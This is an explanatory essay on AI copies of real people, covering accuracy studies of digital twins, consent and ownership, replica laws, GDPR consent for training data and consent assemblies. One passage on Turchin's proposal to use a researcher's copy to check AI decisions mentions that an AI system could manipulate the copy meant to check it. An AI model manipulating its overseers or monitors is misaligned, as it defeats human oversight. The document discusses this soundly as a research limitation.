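In a 2026 revision of the paper, Park and colleagues repeated the test with Claude Opus 5.5. Agents built from demographic details matched 60.4% of participants' answers, those built from the interview matched 69.4%, and those built from the interview and other survey answers matched 72.8%. A smaller model fine-tuned on participants' survey answers matched 75.2%. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

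The figure for interviews alone is close to the 2024 result, despite two years of progress in AI. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the revision removed 27 survey questions that resembled interview questions. Even so, accuracy may now be limited more by what a two-hour interview contains than by how well a model can use it.

Park and colleagues were much more cautious than Turchin about release. In 2024 they offered two levels of access to their agents. Any researcher could see the agents' combined answers to fixed questions. To ask new questions or see individual answers, researchers had to undergo a review, promise non-commercial use and accept audits.

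According to the revision, the researchers have not publicly released the interviews or the agents. Academics can apply for participants' survey answers and the agents' answers to the same questions. Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour, but the participants' consent limits the use of their data to academic research.

Well-known people may have no say in whether or how AI copies of them are made. *InterviewSim* (2026) builds simulations from interviews that are already public, so researchers do not need to interview the subject.

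### Why group averages prove little

Market researchers and social scientists often call AI copies of people digital twins. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes a public dataset for making them, with answers from 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions on subjects such as personality, reasoning and spending. A model given a person's other answers predicted the withheld ones with 71.72% accuracy, which is 87.67% of the consistency people showed when they answered the same questions twice. A model fine-tuned on 500 samples was slightly less accurate, at 69.61%.

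It is hard to tell how much of that accuracy comes from information about the particular person. Suppose four residents rate a proposed tram line from 1 to 7, and two companies make AI copies of them.

| | Ana | Bruno | Carla | Duarte | Average | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 | |
| First company's copies | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Second company's copies | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

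Both companies get the group average exactly right. The first does so by giving everyone the same answer. The second also matches the spread of opinion, but its copy of Ana predicts that she loves a tram line, when she hates it.

Individual accuracy can mislead too. A common measure divides the average error by the range of the scale and subtracts the result from 1. For the first company that gives 1 − 2/6, or 67%, although its copies contain no information about any individual.

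Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used this measure in the largest test so far. They ran 19 new studies with people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset and asked their twins the same questions. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a news article. They also calculated correlations, which show whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did the same. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

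| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (the model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Using the 500 answers did not make the twins significantly more accurate than using 14 demographic details. The answers did improve the correlation, but only to 0.197, which means the twins accounted for about 4% of the variation between people.

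Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. AI twins that answer 3 and 3 are off by one point each, and so are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control.

The test used GPT-4.1, which is now old, but switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not help. The best version Peng and colleagues found had a correlation of 0.232.

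Park and colleagues found a much larger benefit from personal data than Peng and colleagues did, probably because Park's questions were closer to the data. A life story covers family, work and politics, and so does the General Social Survey. Peng and colleagues asked about many things that the original questions had not covered. Park and colleagues accept that an interview about fashion would be little use for predicting exercise habits.

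The twins' errors were also systematic. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. They also rated algorithms in hiring as more acceptable, and targeted advertising as less intrusive, than the people they represented did. A public body that consulted twins about AI policy would therefore overestimate public approval.

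### Can a copy judge as the person would?

In a later proposal on Manifund, a funding site, Turchin separates style from judgment. He scores a copy's style by comparing about 24 features of its replies with the person's real writing. Plain role-play by a language model scores about 63, his corrected copies score 80 to 90 or more, and the person's own writing scores about 92.

He would measure a copy's judgment by giving it decisions it has not seen before, recording its verdicts, and checking how often the person agrees. He also wants to copy an AI safety researcher, with the researcher's consent, and test whether colleagues can tell the copy's answers to technical questions from the researcher's own. If the copy and the researcher agreed often enough, the copy might check AI systems' decisions on the researcher's behalf.

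Turchin writes that "nobody has this number", which may be true of open-ended decisions. Peng and colleagues have measured something similar for survey questions, and their results were discouraging. Turchin acknowledges that a copy might revert to the underlying model's usual behaviour when a question is unfamiliar, as Peng and colleagues' twins largely did. He also acknowledges that agreement might stop improving before it was high enough to be useful, and that an AI system could manipulate the copy meant to check it.

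### What a public project could do with a copy

A large collection of copies could help a project test a questionnaire before it pays real people to answer, but would be a poor substitute for the survey itself. Peng and colleagues roughly calculated that the copies' average answer was about as close to the truth as the average from ten real people. Adding more copies would not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) takes a more careful approach, treating copies' answers as predictions and testing whether they reduce the number of people a study needs.

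On its own, Inês's copy could play a tenant while the non-profit tests its advice service. The test might show that the service misunderstands how she describes damp or asks for documents she does not have. The copy could also answer questions about her housing history, if she had included it in the files and somebody checked the answers.

The files used to make the copy are probably more useful for training a model than the copy's answers, which come only partly from Inês. The files are also the most sensitive part of the donation.

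The project cannot learn from a copy what Inês would think about something new. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every digital twin "by design a lossy representation", and a sideload also reflects the person only up to the date of its files. If the city proposed a rent freeze next year, her copy would produce a fluent opinion about it, but the non-profit would have to ask Inês whether she held that opinion.

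## On what terms may a person release an AI copy?

Unlike a dataset, an AI copy can make new statements in a person's name. If Inês's copy tells a journalist that most tenants in arrears are lazy, readers may take that as her opinion, and she can only deny it.

Someone who has Inês's AI copy can rephrase a question a thousand times until the copy gives an embarrassing answer, whereas a journalist interviewing Inês herself gets an hour, and she can decline to answer. They can also edit the files so that the copy praises her landlord, and publish the results under her name. The files describe her family and friends, so the copy can talk about them too, accurately or not.

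Removing names from the files protects a donor less than they might hope. Karpus and Strasser (2025), in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, describe an experiment by Laokoon, a collective of Berlin-based artists who obtained five years of one person's anonymised Google searches. The artists reconstructed her life, had an actress re-enact it on film, and learned enough to send her a personalised message on Instagram. She often found the reconstruction strikingly accurate, even about how she had felt at particular times. She ended her meeting with the actress when she could no longer tell her own memories from the re-enactment.

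The risks can also grow after release. *Who Owns My AI Twin?* (Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four stages of copying. Imitation reproduces a person's voice, face or style. Simulation models how the person would reason. Emulation acts for the person, such as by managing tasks or writing to others. Replication, still an aspiration, would continue the person's identity, perhaps after death. A copy can move from one stage to the next as people give it more data and autonomy. Inês might agree to a chatbot and find two years later that it is negotiating leases in her name.

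### Five conditions for an acceptable copy

In 2024 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed a "minimally viable permissibility principle" for AI copies of real people. They wanted a rule that most people could accept whatever their moral theory. The principle sets five conditions, as Fenwick and Jurcys (2025) explain in *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract*.

The person must consent to the copy and to its continued use, knowing who is making it and why. Danaher and Nyholm add that the person should be able to try the copy before anyone else does, and to veto its release. The person must also be able to withdraw consent later, and the makers must ask again before they change the copy's form or use.

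The copy must have some positive value, but that value can be small. If Inês makes a copy of herself because talking to it at night amuses her, that is enough. A fraudster's profit doesn't count, because the value has to be one that other people could endorse.

People who interact with the copy must know that it is an AI copy. Otherwise, a patient who hears about a cancer diagnosis from a copy of their doctor would trust it as much as they trust the doctor.

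Somebody must take reasonable steps to reduce the risks. Danaher and Nyholm give this job by default to whoever has the most control over the copy's effects. They suspect this condition is the hardest to meet, because digital files are easy to copy and hard to destroy.

Finally, the situation must not call for the real person. Danaher and Nyholm give the example of somebody who is too busy to talk to their spouse after work and sends a copy instead.

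Fenwick and Jurcys treat the five conditions as minimum requirements and write that people should avoid making a copy that does not meet them. Danaher and Nyholm make the weaker claim that a copy is permissible if it meets all five. In their view, a copy that fails a condition may still be permissible for some other reason. They also leave open whether making a permissible copy is a good idea.

The conditions barely cover people who never meet the copy. Fenwick and Jurcys report an objection from Miyahara and Shimizu (2025), who argue that the principle doesn't account for how cloning a rare talent affects its value. For example, if a leading housing lawyer donated a copy of herself to the tenants' service, other housing lawyers might lose work without having been consulted.

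### Research, open release and release after death

The principle gives quite different results depending on who can use the copy and whether the person is still alive.

| Condition | Researchers only | Anyone may download | The person has died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Can cover named studies | Covers the release, but hardly covers each later use | Depends on instructions left in life |
| Positive value | Likely | Possible, alongside cruel or pointless uses | Possible for relatives and historians |
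| Transparency | Easy, since the researchers know | Users can remove any label | Depends on the operator |
| Risk reduction | The team can limit access and delete the copy | Nobody can recall the files | Needs somebody to take responsibility |
| Real presence not needed | Usually true | The contributor has no control over this | Families may disagree |

A team that included Strasser and the philosopher Daniel Dennett made DigiDan, a research copy of Dennett, by fine-tuning GPT-3 on his work. Even experts struggled to tell its answers from Dennett's, and non-philosophers did no better than chance. Karpus and Strasser report that Dennett consented on two conditions, that no third party would get access and that DigiDan would not outlive him. The team deleted it after his death. Dennett regarded such replicas as counterfeits, so strict terms can evidently make a copy acceptable even to someone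 who dislikes the idea.

Turchin's release of his sideload for any experiments fits the principle much less easily. He understood the technology far better than most contributors would, and he reduced one risk by planting false facts. But he cannot recall files that other people have downloaded or stop someone from using the copy to write to his friends, so the release fails at least the condition on risk reduction. It may still be defensible, since Turchin is an adult who mainly put himself at risk and published text rather than a clone of his voice. A teenager who released a voice clone on the same terms would have a much weaker case.

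A dead person cannot withdraw consent, correct the copy or object to a new use. Danaher and Nyholm think the makers should normally have asked for consent while the person was alive. If the makers did not, they say nobody should make a copy for some period after the death, and they mention the roughly 70 years that copyright often continues. They allow exceptions, such as research on a well-known politician. *Digital dybbuks and virtual golems* applies the principle to copies used in Holocaust testimony, where an invented answer could misrepresent the witness and distort the historical record.

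European law does little to fill this gap. Cunneen, Anand-Finn and colleagues (2025) find in *From bones to bytes* that neither the EU's data protection regulation nor its AI Act gives rights to the dead, although member states can add their own rules on dead people's data. They compare the situation with the old trade in corpses for medical research. A professor in Dublin told his students that the law could not punish them for taking only the body, but that taking even a stocking was "a hanging matter". Similarly, copyright may still protect a dead woman's letters when EU data protection law no longer protects the facts in them.

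Cunneen and colleagues recommend a data-donor card, trustees for people's data, and a right to have one's digital twin continued or erased. For a donated copy, the trustee seems the most useful, because the non-profit could ask the trustee about new uses. Dennett's condition was simpler and required only that the team keep its word.

### Towards an international consensus

Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* that people should treat copies as tools for specific contexts and assess each use in its own setting. Their two-tier framework, based on harm and proportionality, draws on four values: permission to use the information, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. The weight of each value can vary between fields such as medicine, education and entertainment.

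This approach is sensible because authenticity hardly matters when Inês's copy tests a form for the non-profit, but would matter a great deal if a widower talked to a copy of his wife every evening. It also shows the problem with releasing a copy to everyone for every purpose, since nobody can weigh harm against benefit without knowing who will use the copy or why.

The paper describes itself as working towards an international consensus, which has not yet been reached. Its 23 authors include Nyholm and Jurcys, but the paper does not commit any government or AI company to anything.

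### Should people own their copies?

Suppose a company builds a copy of Inês from her public posts. Fenwick and Jurcys say that the copy should belong to her because it is an extension of her. They say she should have enforceable rights to exclude others, authorise uses and benefit from the value that her data generates. Jurcys and colleagues appeal to a widely held intuition that personal data belongs to the person it describes. They argue that a copy built from such data should therefore belong to that person too. Jurcys co-founded Prifina, a personal data company, and so has a commercial as well as an academic interest in this argument.

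Ownership would have practical advantages. Inês could demand that the company delete the copy without first proving that it had defamed her or cost her money. She could also move it elsewhere if the company closed, as often happens with projects of this kind.

However, Inês's copy contains a lot that is not hers. Its answers depend on a language model that somebody else trained, and its files include text that other people wrote. If personal data belongs to whoever it describes, then Tomás owns the small part of Inês's copy that describes him.

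Owners can also normally sell what they own. If Inês were short of money, she might sell her copy permanently to a company that screens tenants. If the copy is an extension of her, that seems to be a reason to forbid the sale. Karpus and Strasser develop this claim from the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as continuing memories and intentions. They suggest that a replica could in some circumstances be a genuine extension of someone's personhood, though not the same person. A right to control such a replica would be more like a right over one's own body than ownership of a car.

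Inês would therefore be better off with a right to refuse, license and withdraw that she could not sell.

### Can someone consent to any use at all?

A contributor might want to go further than Turchin and let anyone use a copy for any purpose, for ever. The usual argument for allowing this starts from self-ownership. People own themselves, and owners may let others use what they own, even unwisely. Inês's memories, manner and likeness are part of her, so she may let anyone do anything with a copy of them. Adults may publish memoirs that ruin their reputations, and stopping Inês would be treating a competent adult like a child.

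A person who gives blanket consent when releasing an AI copy of herself cannot know what she is agreeing to. She may imagine a chatbot that plays a tenant, while somebody with a better model might later use the same files to persuade her friends to lend money. A defender of blanket consent can reply that she knows unexpected uses will occur, and that a memoirist accepts the same uncertainty. But a memoir's text stays the same, whereas a stronger model can do more with the same files. It therefore seems reasonable for a licence to record consent to unknown uses of a familiar kind, but not to whatever becomes technically possible.

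Her copy also affects people who have agreed to nothing. The defender may reply that memoirists write about their families without permission, but a memoirist chooses every sentence, while the copy would answer questions about Tomás that Inês had never considered. Inês could take out the names, but Laokoon's experiment suggests that somebody could still work out who he is. This is the strongest objection to the argument because owning herself gives Inês no authority over Tomás, so we can accept that she owns herself and still limit what she may release.

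Inês might also come to regret a release that she cannot undo. Adults make other irreversible choices, such as donating a kidney, so irreversibility alone is not a reason to forbid release. But a kidney donor has medical checks first and gives something up only once, while a public copy can cause new harm every year. That difference is a better reason to delay release than to prohibit it. The non-profit could keep the copy under controlled access for a year and show Inês what users asked and how it answered. She could then decide about open release with some idea of the consequences.

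Danaher is more cautious, and declined the chance to duplicate himself. According to the summary of *Technical Morality with John Danaher*, an episode of the podcast Pondering AI, he emphasises how hard it is to reduce the risks once a copy has been released.

A broad permission can be reasonable if it excludes fraud, impersonation and any use in which the copy acts on the contributor's behalf. It should also exclude material about other people unless they have agreed or nobody could recognise them.

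### How the law limits these grants

California already refuses to enforce some open-ended grants. The California Legislature's *Labor Code section 927*, as it stood in December 2025, applies to contracts for personal or professional services. A clause that allows a digital replica is unenforceable for new performances if it meets three conditions together:

- The replica would replace work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
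- The clause does not describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms.
- Neither a lawyer nor a union represented the person in the way the section requires.

A vague clause can also survive if the uses fit the contract and the basic character of the original recording or photography.

*State Laws Regulating AI in Entertainment Industry*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), quotes a clause that the bill's author gave as an example of what the law would defeat. In it, a "Player" consents to the use of their name and voice, "actual or simulated". The firm also describes a parallel New York law, which covers contracts signed or modified from 2025 onwards.

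California's rule protects people with little bargaining power, but it does not ban blanket consent. An actor whose lawyer negotiated the deal can still sign a vague clause, provided the contract states the commercial terms clearly. The rule would not help with a donated sideload either, because a donation is not normally a contract for services. It also covers only highly realistic representations of a voice or visual likeness, which excludes a copy that answers only in text, however well it imitates the person.

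The NO FAKES Act, a bill before the US Congress, would go further by giving everyone a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. Under the version introduced in May 2026, people could license this right during their lives but could not transfer it outright, according to IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026). After death, the right could pass to others for up to 70 years. The Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* (2026) adds that a licence would have to be in writing, describe the intended uses specifically, and last no more than ten years while the person is alive. A permanent licence covering any use would therefore meet neither the time limit nor the requirement to describe specific uses.

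The committee's text, published by the U.S. Congress, defines "right holder" to include anyone who has acquired the right to authorise uses, including through a licence. A contributor would therefore be wise to license only particular uses and keep the power to approve others.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, as Senator Marsha Blackburn's office announced in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that on 30 September Cruz blocked a Blackburn bill, presumably this one, that would let people sue over AI deepfakes.

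A second California bill expands the prohibitions on replicas of a deceased personality's voice or likeness, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to amend its copyright law to protect people against realistic digital imitations.

Likeness laws would matter most for copies that nobody can recall. If Inês licensed a voice clone for ten years under a law like NO FAKES, the files would still exist in the eleventh year, but she could sue anyone who kept using them to make recordings. Because she lives in Lisbon, her main protection today is EU data protection law, which lets her withdraw her consent whatever the licence says.

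### RSL Media's consent registry

People can also state publicly what they permit. RSL Media (2026), a non-profit whose founders include the actor Cate Blanchett, launched a Human Consent Standard in May 2026, followed by a free public registry in June (*Actor and Producer Cate Blanchett and EU Parliament Member Eva Maydell Launch*, 2026). A person verifies their identity, activates a Human Consent ID and sets AI systems' use of their identity to allowed, allowed with terms, or prohibited.

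Identity here includes a person's name, image, likeness, voice, movement and other personal attributes. Settings for creative work, characters and marks are due later. The registry turns each choice into a machine-readable signal that an AI system can check before using the person's identity. Actors and others with agents can send requests through their agents.

The standard extends Really Simple Licensing, an existing way to publish terms for how AI may use online content. RightsTech's *Putting the Brakes on Deepfakes* explains that the new terms apply to the person rather than to individual files. This suits AI copies well, because Inês's refusal would cover a voice clone that somebody made from a recording she had never heard of.

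In May the specification was public but not yet final, according to heise online's *Hollywood heavyweights support new rights standard for AI systems*. Enforcement is the bigger weakness. Gizmodo's *Cate Blanchett Launches Human Consent Registry to Help Protect Your Likeness* notes that there seems to be no way to make AI companies comply. Somebody who runs a downloaded copy at home has even less reason to check the registry. It might still help in court where a likeness law applies, because a dated refusal would make it harder for a user to claim they thought they had permission.

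The middle setting would be right for Inês, with terms that allow only the tenants' service. The green setting amounts to blanket consent, and somebody could choose it in a moment without considering any of the objections above.

### If a copy could have interests of its own

Turchin wrote that his sideload had also consented to experiments. Such a statement is weak evidence today, because the language model had instructions to answer as Turchin would and files describing a man who wants people to copy and study him. It would probably agree whether or not it had any interests. Given files about someone who hated the idea, the same model would probably refuse. An operator could test this by deleting the passages about digital immortality and asking again.

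If a future copy could have experiences, the original person's consent would no longer be enough. Permission for "any experiments" might include painful ones, and the copy would suffer rather than the person who consented. Open release would be especially hard to justify, because nobody could count the running copies or see how users treated them.

Deletion would become difficult too. Dennett's team could delete DigiDan simply because he had asked. If a copy had an interest in continuing to exist, the contributor's right to withdraw would conflict with that interest, and someone else would have to represent the copy.

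## What makes consent to AI training adequate?

In the EU, the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and the organisation relying on it must be able to prove that the person agreed.

Suppose the clinic that treats Inês's asthma asks patients to donate their records, including the doctors' notes, to a university that wants to predict asthma attacks. Her consent is freely given only if she can refuse, or change her mind later, without getting worse treatment. To make it specific, the clinic must name the purpose and offer a separate choice for any other purpose. To make it informed, the clinic must tell her at least who will use the records and why. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data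 protection authorities, adds in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) that she must know what type of data the project will use and that she can withdraw her consent. If other organisations will rely on the same consent, the clinic has to name them too.

Inês must also actively show that she agrees. The regulation's introductory text, on EUR-Lex, rules out silence and pre-ticked boxes. If she agreed with one tap in the clinic's app, the clinic could not require her to withdraw by post. Her withdrawal would not make past use of her data unlawful. Whether a trained model can lose what it learned from her data is a separate problem.

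Some organisations will struggle to get freely given consent because of the power they hold. Employees can rarely refuse their employer without worrying about the consequences. Under the GDPR, consent is also unlikely to be freely given when a public authority asks for it, and for public-interest AI that authority may be a ministry. The EDPB does accept consent when refusing has no negative consequences. Its example is a town that asks for residents' email addresses to send them roadworks updates that it also publishes on its website. A city could perhaps ask tenants to donate their chats on the same basis, provided that refusing had no effect on their place on the housing list.

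A project may not need consent, because consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. Another is legitimate interest, for which the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) set three conditions: the interest must be lawful and clearly stated, the organisation must need the data, and the person's rights must not outweigh the interest. Private companies often rely on this ground when they scrape the web, according to the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026). A company might therefore lawfully train on Inês's public posts without asking her, while a charity that relies on her consent has to meet every condition for consent above.

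Health records have more protection. Whatever its legal ground, the clinic also needs a specific exemption to use them, such as explicit consent or a law that authorises the research. The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, but deleting names does not make records anonymous if somebody could reasonably work out who a patient is. Doctors' notes often contain enough detail for that.

### Can access depend on consent?

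Offering access in return for data can undermine free consent. The GDPR presumes that consent is not free if people must give it to get a service that could work without it. A chatbot needs Inês's question to answer it, but does not need to train on it afterwards. If the tenants' service answered only if she agreed to training, she would have to consent to get help, and a tenant facing eviction is in a poor position to negotiate.

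The EDPB rejects the argument that the data in such a scheme is necessary because the contract is an exchange of data for access. In its view, this reasoning would turn personal data into a means of payment. It allows exceptions but expects them to be very rare. WildChat, which offered its free chatbots only to people who accepted data collection, would probably have failed this test if it had relied on consent under EU law.

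Companies may offer some rewards for consent. In the EDPB's examples, a fashion retailer may offer personalised discounts to customers who share their preferences, because customers who withdraw still get the general discounts. A magazine may let readers on its mailing list buy make-up shortly before it goes on general sale. By contrast, if a lifestyle app works less well after a user stops it from tracking her movements, the developer has penalised her for withdrawing. Her consent was therefore never valid, and the developer must delete the movement data.

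Free use of a model could fall on either side of this line. Giving contributors a tool a month before everyone else resembles the make-up offer. Taking the tool away from Inês when she withdraws consent resembles the app. The safest design gives everyone the same service and asks about donation separately, as Public AI does. A project cannot offer ChatGPT as the alternative for people who decline to donate, since the EDPB requires the alternative to come from the same provider. This removes much of the exchange of data for model access that some proposals depend on.

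The clinic has even less freedom to set conditions. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a consultation draft, allow it to ask for a single consent when treatment and research are intertwined, as they can be in clinical research. It may not make ordinary asthma care conditional on a donation to an AI project.

### One donation under four kinds of consent

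Three years later, a non-profit laboratory asks the clinic for the donated notes to train a general-purpose language model, which could answer medical questions but also write code and speeches. Whether the clinic can agree depends on the kind of consent it obtained.

Specific consent covers one stated purpose. Inês agreed to a study that predicts asthma attacks, so the clinic must ask her again or find another legal ground to use her data for another purpose. The GDPR presumes that scientific research is compatible with the data's original purpose, but the EDPB explains that this only spares the clinic from comparing the two purposes. The clinic still needs a legal ground, and the old consent is not enough if the new use goes beyond it.

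The laboratory would also have to show that it is doing scientific research. According to Digital Policy Alert, the draft guidelines' six factors for judging this include a methodical approach, ethical standards, verifiability and independence. A team that studies how models learn from medical notes and publishes its methods has a good case, but the case is weaker if the team mainly wants to offer the public a chatbot, even if it makes no profit.

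The legal definition of research may also change. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) describes a European Commission proposal from November 2025 to add a definition to the GDPR for the first time. A year later, in its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, Science Europe was still asking for amendments ahead of the final negotiations.

Broad consent covers an area of research when nobody can name the projects in advance. Researchers must follow recognised ethical standards and add safeguards to make up for the vagueness. If Inês had agreed to research on lung disease, the clinic could use her notes in a new study of air pollution without asking again. The general-purpose model would fall outside that area, because most of its uses have nothing to do with lungs. Wording broad enough to include the model, such as "any future research", would hardly define an area, and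 the EDPB does not accept generic research as a reason to keep data.

Under dynamic consent, the clinic asks about each project once its purpose is known, and patients can change their answers later. The clinic would message Inês to tell her which laboratory is involved, what the model is for and whether anyone will be able to download its weights. She could refuse and stay in the asthma study.

Dynamic consent fits the request best, but it takes work. Some patients will have died or changed their phone numbers, and the clinic cannot count silence as agreement. Patients who reply may also differ from those who don't, which could make the data less representative. If requests come every week, people will start tapping "yes" without reading.

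Even a patient who reads everything cannot know what the model will produce. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) gives the example of a voice actor who agrees to have recordings used for audiobooks. A model trained on those recordings could later make the actor's voice endorse a politician or give financial advice. Pistilli and Trevelin conclude that people can consent to their data being used in training, but cannot meaningfully consent to everything the model might generate from it.

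Nobody can foresee a model's outputs, but if adequate consent required that, it would be impossible in medicine too. A patient who joins a drug trial does not know how the drug will affect her, but she knows what kind of risk she is taking and that somebody can stop the trial. The laboratory could offer something similar by keeping the weights private, testing for memorised text and listing the services that will run on the model. If it published the weights, nobody could set those limits or stop the uses that went wrong. Consent to a controlled model can therefore be adequate even if consent to an open-weight model trained on the same notes is doubtful.

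Collective consent means that a group decides together, often through representatives. A panel of patients might accept the laboratory's request if the weights stay private. Under current EU law, the panel's decision could not replace Inês's explicit consent, but it could help the clinic reject bad requests without asking every patient.

The EDPB allows organisations to combine broad and dynamic consent. That would suit the clinic, which could rely on broad consent for lung research and ask again about anything else.

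### The Swiss experiment

Giving people more say over their data might also make them more willing to donate it. Wildemann and Ambach tested this with their Swiss ballot chatbot in January and February 2026. Participants asked the chatbot two or three questions about upcoming ballot initiatives. They then saw one of four randomly assigned versions of a request to donate their anonymised conversation for AI training.

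The simplest version had a short text and a choice between donating and declining. Another added a data label, modelled on food nutrition labels, which showed who had built the model, where its data came from and how it protected privacy. A third replaced the label with a consent dashboard, where people chose how much of the conversation to share, for what purposes, where to store it and for how long. The last version had both the label and the dashboard.

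| Version of the request | Participants | Agreed to donate | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text only | 50 | 45 | 90.0% |
| Data label | 53 | 48 | 90.6% |
| Consent dashboard | 45 | 42 | 93.3% |
| Label and dashboard | 57 | 53 | 93.0% |
| All | 205 | 188 | 91.7% |

Neither feature had a detectable effect, partly because the donation rate was already so high that it had little room to rise (a ceiling effect). With the short text, nine people agreed for every one who declined. If the dashboard had doubled those odds to 18 to one, the donation rate would have risen only from 90% to about 95%. In a group of 50, that is a difference of two or three people, which chance could easily produce or hide. The results are compatible with the dashboard doing anything from roughly halving the odds to quadrupling them.

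Wildemann and Ambach go further and argue that the features had no effect. They calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. These favoured "no effect" by about ten to one for the label and eight to one for the dashboard. However, they assumed that if a feature did have an effect, any donation rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely. The result is therefore evidence mainly against large effects, and a small one could still exist.

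The experiment is an even weaker test of transparency, because the label did not make people feel significantly better informed. The dashboard did make people feel more in control, raising the average score from 4.35 to 4.84 out of 6.

The choices people made with the dashboard are more informative than the donation rates. Of the 102 people who used it, including seven who then declined to donate, 73.5% were willing to share the full conversation. But 67.6% allowed only academic research, 59.8% wanted deletion once the research had served its purpose, and 47.1% accepted only Swiss servers. Since the researchers assigned the versions at random, many people who saw only a "yes" button would probably have set similar limits if they could. A project that treated their "yes" as permission to publish the conversations for anyone to reuse would have gone beyond what most wanted.

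The researchers never stored the donated conversations or trained a model on them, and participants learned this only at the end. Participants therefore believed their decision counted, which makes it better evidence than an answer to a hypothetical question. But they had typed only a few questions about public votes, and some explained that they did not regard these as personal. Their decision is weak evidence of whether they would donate years of medical notes.

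The participants were also unusually likely to favour donation. About half were recruited through LinkedIn, university networks and personal contacts, and almost half had a university degree. More educated people were more likely to donate, and older people less likely. Recruitment through contacts cannot fully explain the high rate of agreement, though, because 92.9% of those from a commercial survey panel also agreed.

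The 91.7% excludes another 79 people who started the survey but did not finish. If reluctant people were more likely to give up, the true rate would be lower. The request also came from an academic project supporting Swiss democracy, which is awkward to refuse.

### Willingness and actual donation

Other research suggests that people's stated willingness to donate data may not match what they do. Wildemann and Ambach cite work by Norberg and colleagues (2007) on how people who worry a lot about privacy still hand over personal details when they use a service. Surveys can therefore underestimate how much people will disclose, at least to companies. For medical research, Skatova and Goulding (2019) link willingness to donate with a wish to help others, and Wildemann and Ambach add that it depends heavily on trust in the recipient.

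Users of WildChat and the French service compar:IA had to agree before they could chat, so the totals show how many people wanted a free chatbot, not how many would have donated if agreeing had been optional. The Swiss participants had a free choice but did not actually donate anything.

A better test would give everyone the same chatbot, ask for real transcripts, and count how many people agree and how many withdraw over the following year.

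### Data about several people

Inês's medical notes record that her mother has asthma and her brother smokes. As with Tomás's rent arrears, she cannot give permission on her relatives' behalf, and asking everyone mentioned in several thousand records would be nearly impossible.

*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with photographs. If someone uploads pictures of friends who have no account on the platform, then deletes their own account, the platform may be unable to work out whom to ask for consent. Similarly, a smart speaker can record a babysitter.

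Donated data can also affect people it doesn't mention. Pistilli and Trevelin recall that the American retailer Target learned to recognise pregnant customers from purchases such as vitamins and unscented products. A company that learns such a pattern from some customers can apply it to others who never agreed to help. If enough of the clinic's patients donate, a model might infer the health of patients who refused.

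Individual consent also takes a lot of people's time. Wildemann and Ambach cite an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person encounters in a year would take about 76 working days. Even informed consent may give people little influence over what happens next. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, argue that meaningful participation requires information, then consent, and then the power to shape the result. One patient is unlikely to have that power alone.

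### Consent assemblies and social licensing

Kyi and colleagues propose that randomly chosen groups decide on behalf of everyone affected. These consent assemblies follow the model of citizens' assemblies, which Ireland has used for questions such as abortion. A regulator or company would submit a request to use data. The organisers would invite thousands of people at random and draw members by lot from those who accept, so that the group matches the population in age, gender and income, and perhaps in attitudes to privacy.

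The members would hear from the company and from independent experts, then discuss the request. They could accept it, reject it or accept it with conditions. Kyi and colleagues suggest passing on only recommendations that at least 75% of members support, and calling a new assembly when the technology or the law changes.

In one of their imagined cases, a start-up wants to buy photographs that people uploaded to several platforms and use them to train an image generator. The assembly includes people who never used the platforms, since they may appear in the photographs. The assembly refuses the request because users had agreed to data sharing before they could have known about such technology.

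Nobody has tested the proposal, and the people who proposed it wrote the refusal themselves. They do cite research in which 75% of the policies that citizens' assemblies proposed had more than 90% support among members. This suggests that a small group can reach agreement after long discussion, but not that people outside the group would feel bound by it.

A full citizens' assembly may involve about 100 people for 20 days, which is far too much for one clinic. A panel of 15 patients could meet for a day or two, although it cannot represent everyone with an unusual illness.

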